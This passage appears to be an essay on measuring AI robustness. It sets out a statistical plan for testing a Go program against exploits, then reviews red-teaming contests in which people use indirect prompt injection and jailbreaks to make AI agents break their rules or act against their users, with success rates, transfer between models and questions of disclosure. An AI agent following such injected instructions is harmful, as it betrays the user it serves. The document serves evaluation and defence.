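Finally, the organiser should announce the number of games and the pass mark in advance, and publish every loss and every abandoned game. In the OpenAI Arena, leaving out the abandoned games raises the program's loss rate by about three-quarters.

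### A plan with numbers

Suppose an organiser wants to test a Go program at 4,096 visits:

1. **Practice.** Ten teams each get a copy of the program for three months. They share 5,000 V100 days of computing to train attackers, a little over twice what the original cyclic attack on KataGo used.
2. **Submission.** Each team hands in its exploits, either as programs or as written methods that a person can follow.
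3. **Measurement.** The organiser plays 300 fresh games with each exploit against the frozen program. If the program never loses, it passes for that exploit.
4. **Repair.** The owner repairs the program. The organiser repeats the 300 games with each old exploit, and the teams get another three months to attack the new version.

The games have to be fresh because teams will submit whatever did best in practice, and some of that success will be luck. If a team tries 1,000 variations of an attack for 20 games each, and every variation has a true win rate of 1 per cent, about 17 of them will win two or more of their practice games, an apparent success rate of at least 10 per cent. The fresh games must also differ from one another, because if the program and the attacker always make the same moves in the same position, 300 games are one game repeated.

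If the program wins all 300 games, the exploit's success rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (by the rule of three). A person following a written method may not have time to play 300 games of Go. If the program wins all of 30 games instead, the upper limit is 9.5 per cent.

A pass mark of no losses is strict, because a program that loses to an exploit only once in 1,000 games would still fail 26 per cent of the time. The organiser could instead play 473 games and allow one loss, which supports the same 1 per cent limit and reduces that program's chance of failing to 8 per cent.

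Testing more exploits raises the chance that the program passes at least one test by luck. If it loses 1 per cent of games to each of ten exploits and plays 300 games against each, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it goes unbeaten against at least one. To be 95 per cent confident that the program loses less than 1 per cent of games to every exploit, the organiser needs 528 games against each without a loss.

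These calculations don't cover undiscovered attacks. KataGo's developers repaired it against one ring attack, but a modified version of the attack then beat it. The organiser should describe the search as well as the result, for example, "Ten teams with a copy of the program, three months and 5,000 V100 days found no attack that wins more than 1 per cent of games." This is a narrower claim than "the program is robust", but a buyer can compare the teams' resources with those of the attackers they expect to face.

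### Prize contests for AI agents

Public contests with many of these features already exist for AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks such as sorting email or editing code. Contestants try to make an agent break its rules or act against its user. In an indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, explains why a contest needs live attackers. Models increasingly resist known, fixed attacks, but real adversaries keep looking for new ones and tailor them to particular targets. Microsoft's contest of December 2024 to February 2025 went further in one respect by having people develop adaptive attacks, which are designed against specific defences, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners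 of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

Two of Gray Swan's contests have detailed published analyses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the Agent Red Teaming challenge, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

| | Agent Red Teaming, March–April 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 |
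|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Contestants broke every model in both contests. The nearly equal overall success rates do not show that models had stopped improving, because the second contest used different models and tasks, and its entrants usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. A success rate also depends on what is counted. The analysis of the first contest gives an average of 12.7 per cent because it counts successes per user session, not per attempt. An organiser should decide on this definition and the number of games in advance.

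In the second contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people, so the gap is unlikely to come from people concentrating on one famous target. Hiding the models' names makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the entrants weaker than real attackers, who usually know which product they are attacking.

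Results varied a lot between tasks, which the averages don't show. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario on average, so it withstood a fairly serious effort in many of the other 24. But those attempts mixed good and bad ideas from people of varying skill, so they aren't equivalent to 300 fresh trials of one promising exploit, and they don't put an upper limit on how often a better attack would succeed.

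Dziemian and colleagues ran something like the fresh trials when they retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Many attacks failed even against the model they had originally beaten, although those that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked on them again at least half the time. A single success in a contest is therefore decent evidence of a weakness, but poor evidence of how reliably someone could exploit it.

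Attacks transferred mostly from harder models to easier ones. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to beat, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 2025 contest showed the same tendency, and *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15 to 50 per cent. An organiser with limited time could therefore have the best attackers target the hardest model, then try their successful attacks on the others.

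These contests differ from the plan above. Entrants had three weeks or a month, and attacked through a website without a copy of the model. In the second contest, most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to break. On the other hand, entrants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, information that a real attacker would often lack. More time or a trained attacker could raise the rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, so their description of these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks is too strong.

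### Does the pattern from Go hold elsewhere?

KataGo is a very strong Go player with a weakness that took a lot of computing to find but is easy to exploit. Language models can have weaknesses that are easy both to find and to exploit. Contestants needed no special computing to find their attacks. When researchers replayed a selection of attacks from the first contest on 19 models, most agents broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. In the second contest, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

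Highly capable models evidently do not always fail cheaply, though. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a July 2026 test of how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

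But surviving one test does not show that a system is robust. Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that a British government agency got past GPT-5.6's safeguards the same month. The two teams may have had different access, budgets or versions of the safeguards, so a published result needs to state all three.

### Are newer and more capable models harder to break?

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in October 2026 that developers had made their models substantially more robust since the company's first contest in 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that skilled entrants in 2024 could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Gray Swan works for several of those developers, so Fredrikson's claim calls for some caution, but other evidence supports it.

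In the late 2025 contest, the more capable Claude models were harder to break. Attackers succeeded in 1.3 per cent of attempts against Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tried one fixed set of attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time on three small, older models that anyone can download, 56 per cent on GPT-4o, and 11 per cent on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.

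However, replaying old attacks makes new models look more robust than they are. The collection included attacks contestants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. The repaired versions of KataGo also did very well against old attacks. A fair comparison would give attackers equal time to work on each model.

Across developers, the link between capability and robustness is weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but it was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, this is little evidence either way. A standard 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.74, a strong link, to +0.29, a weak link in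 the opposite direction.

Individual comparisons are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against one and 4.8 per cent against the other. In the earlier contest, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve to match. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Their explanation fits the evidence best, because robustness gains appear mainly where developers have worked on robustness, and some very capable models lack them.

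Models still differ widely in the most recent results. In a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates ranged from 0.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The lowest rate is a little below that of the 2025 contest and the highest is above it, but the contests differed too much to establish a trend. A buyer who assumed that any model released in 2026 was safer than Claude Opus 4.5 could be badly wrong.

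Trained attackers can also break models that resist people and fixed tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used an automated attacker on four versions of Gemini and several downloadable models. It concludes that even the most robust of these models remain vulnerable to its strongest attacks. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google's products add to Gemini, so the result applies to the models, not to the products customers use. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest was closer to real use because it tested agents with the software that companies deploy around them, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

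### Costs and objections

Publishing an attack helps other attackers, especially if it works on many models. An attack that beats the most robust model will probably beat most of the others, so they remain exposed even if one developer fixes its own model quickly. Dziemian and colleagues therefore gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data only to the British and American government institutes. They published just 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every model whose weights are private. For another contest, the rules in Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* require entrants to keep their exploits private until 30 days after the contest ends.

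Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6 but decided not to release the attacker, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found only one adaptive attacker that anyone can download and rerun, and it had very little success even against the previous generation of models. A developer who used only that tool could easily get a reassuring result. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules, the budget and all the success rates immediately, let independent testers use the attacks under supervision, and release the details after the affected developers have had time to fix the weaknesses.

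Prizes also attract some skills and not others. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, so skilled attackers are not always where a security company would look for them. Fredrikson says that attacking agents now takes more technical expertise and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Falling success rates could therefore mean that the models have improved or that the best attackers have left.

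A contest's results can depend heavily on one entrant. In late 2025, a single entrant contributed a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that entrant, several models might have looked considerably safer. Larger prizes would make a contest less likely to miss such people. The 2025 contest's $40,000 prize fund was about $86 per entrant, and someone with a reliable attack on a product that handles money may be able to earn more elsewhere. The October 2026 contest offered $300,000, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Developers are an obvious source of prize money, but they shouldn't also decide what counts as a failure. In the 2025 contest, entrants could appeal an automated judge's decision to experts at the UK AI Security Institute.

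Results also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, so a six-month contest may finish after the models it tests have been replaced. A shorter contest would be more current but would give attackers less time to find weaknesses that are hard to discover. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection contest with new scenarios and models, holding it six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

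New scenarios prevent developers from training on the test, but they make rounds hard to compare. An organiser could solve this by keeping one old model, unchanged, in every round. If attackers' success rate against that model doubled, the tasks had probably become easier or the entrants more skilled. A higher success rate against a developer's latest model would then not necessarily mean that it was less robust than the one before.
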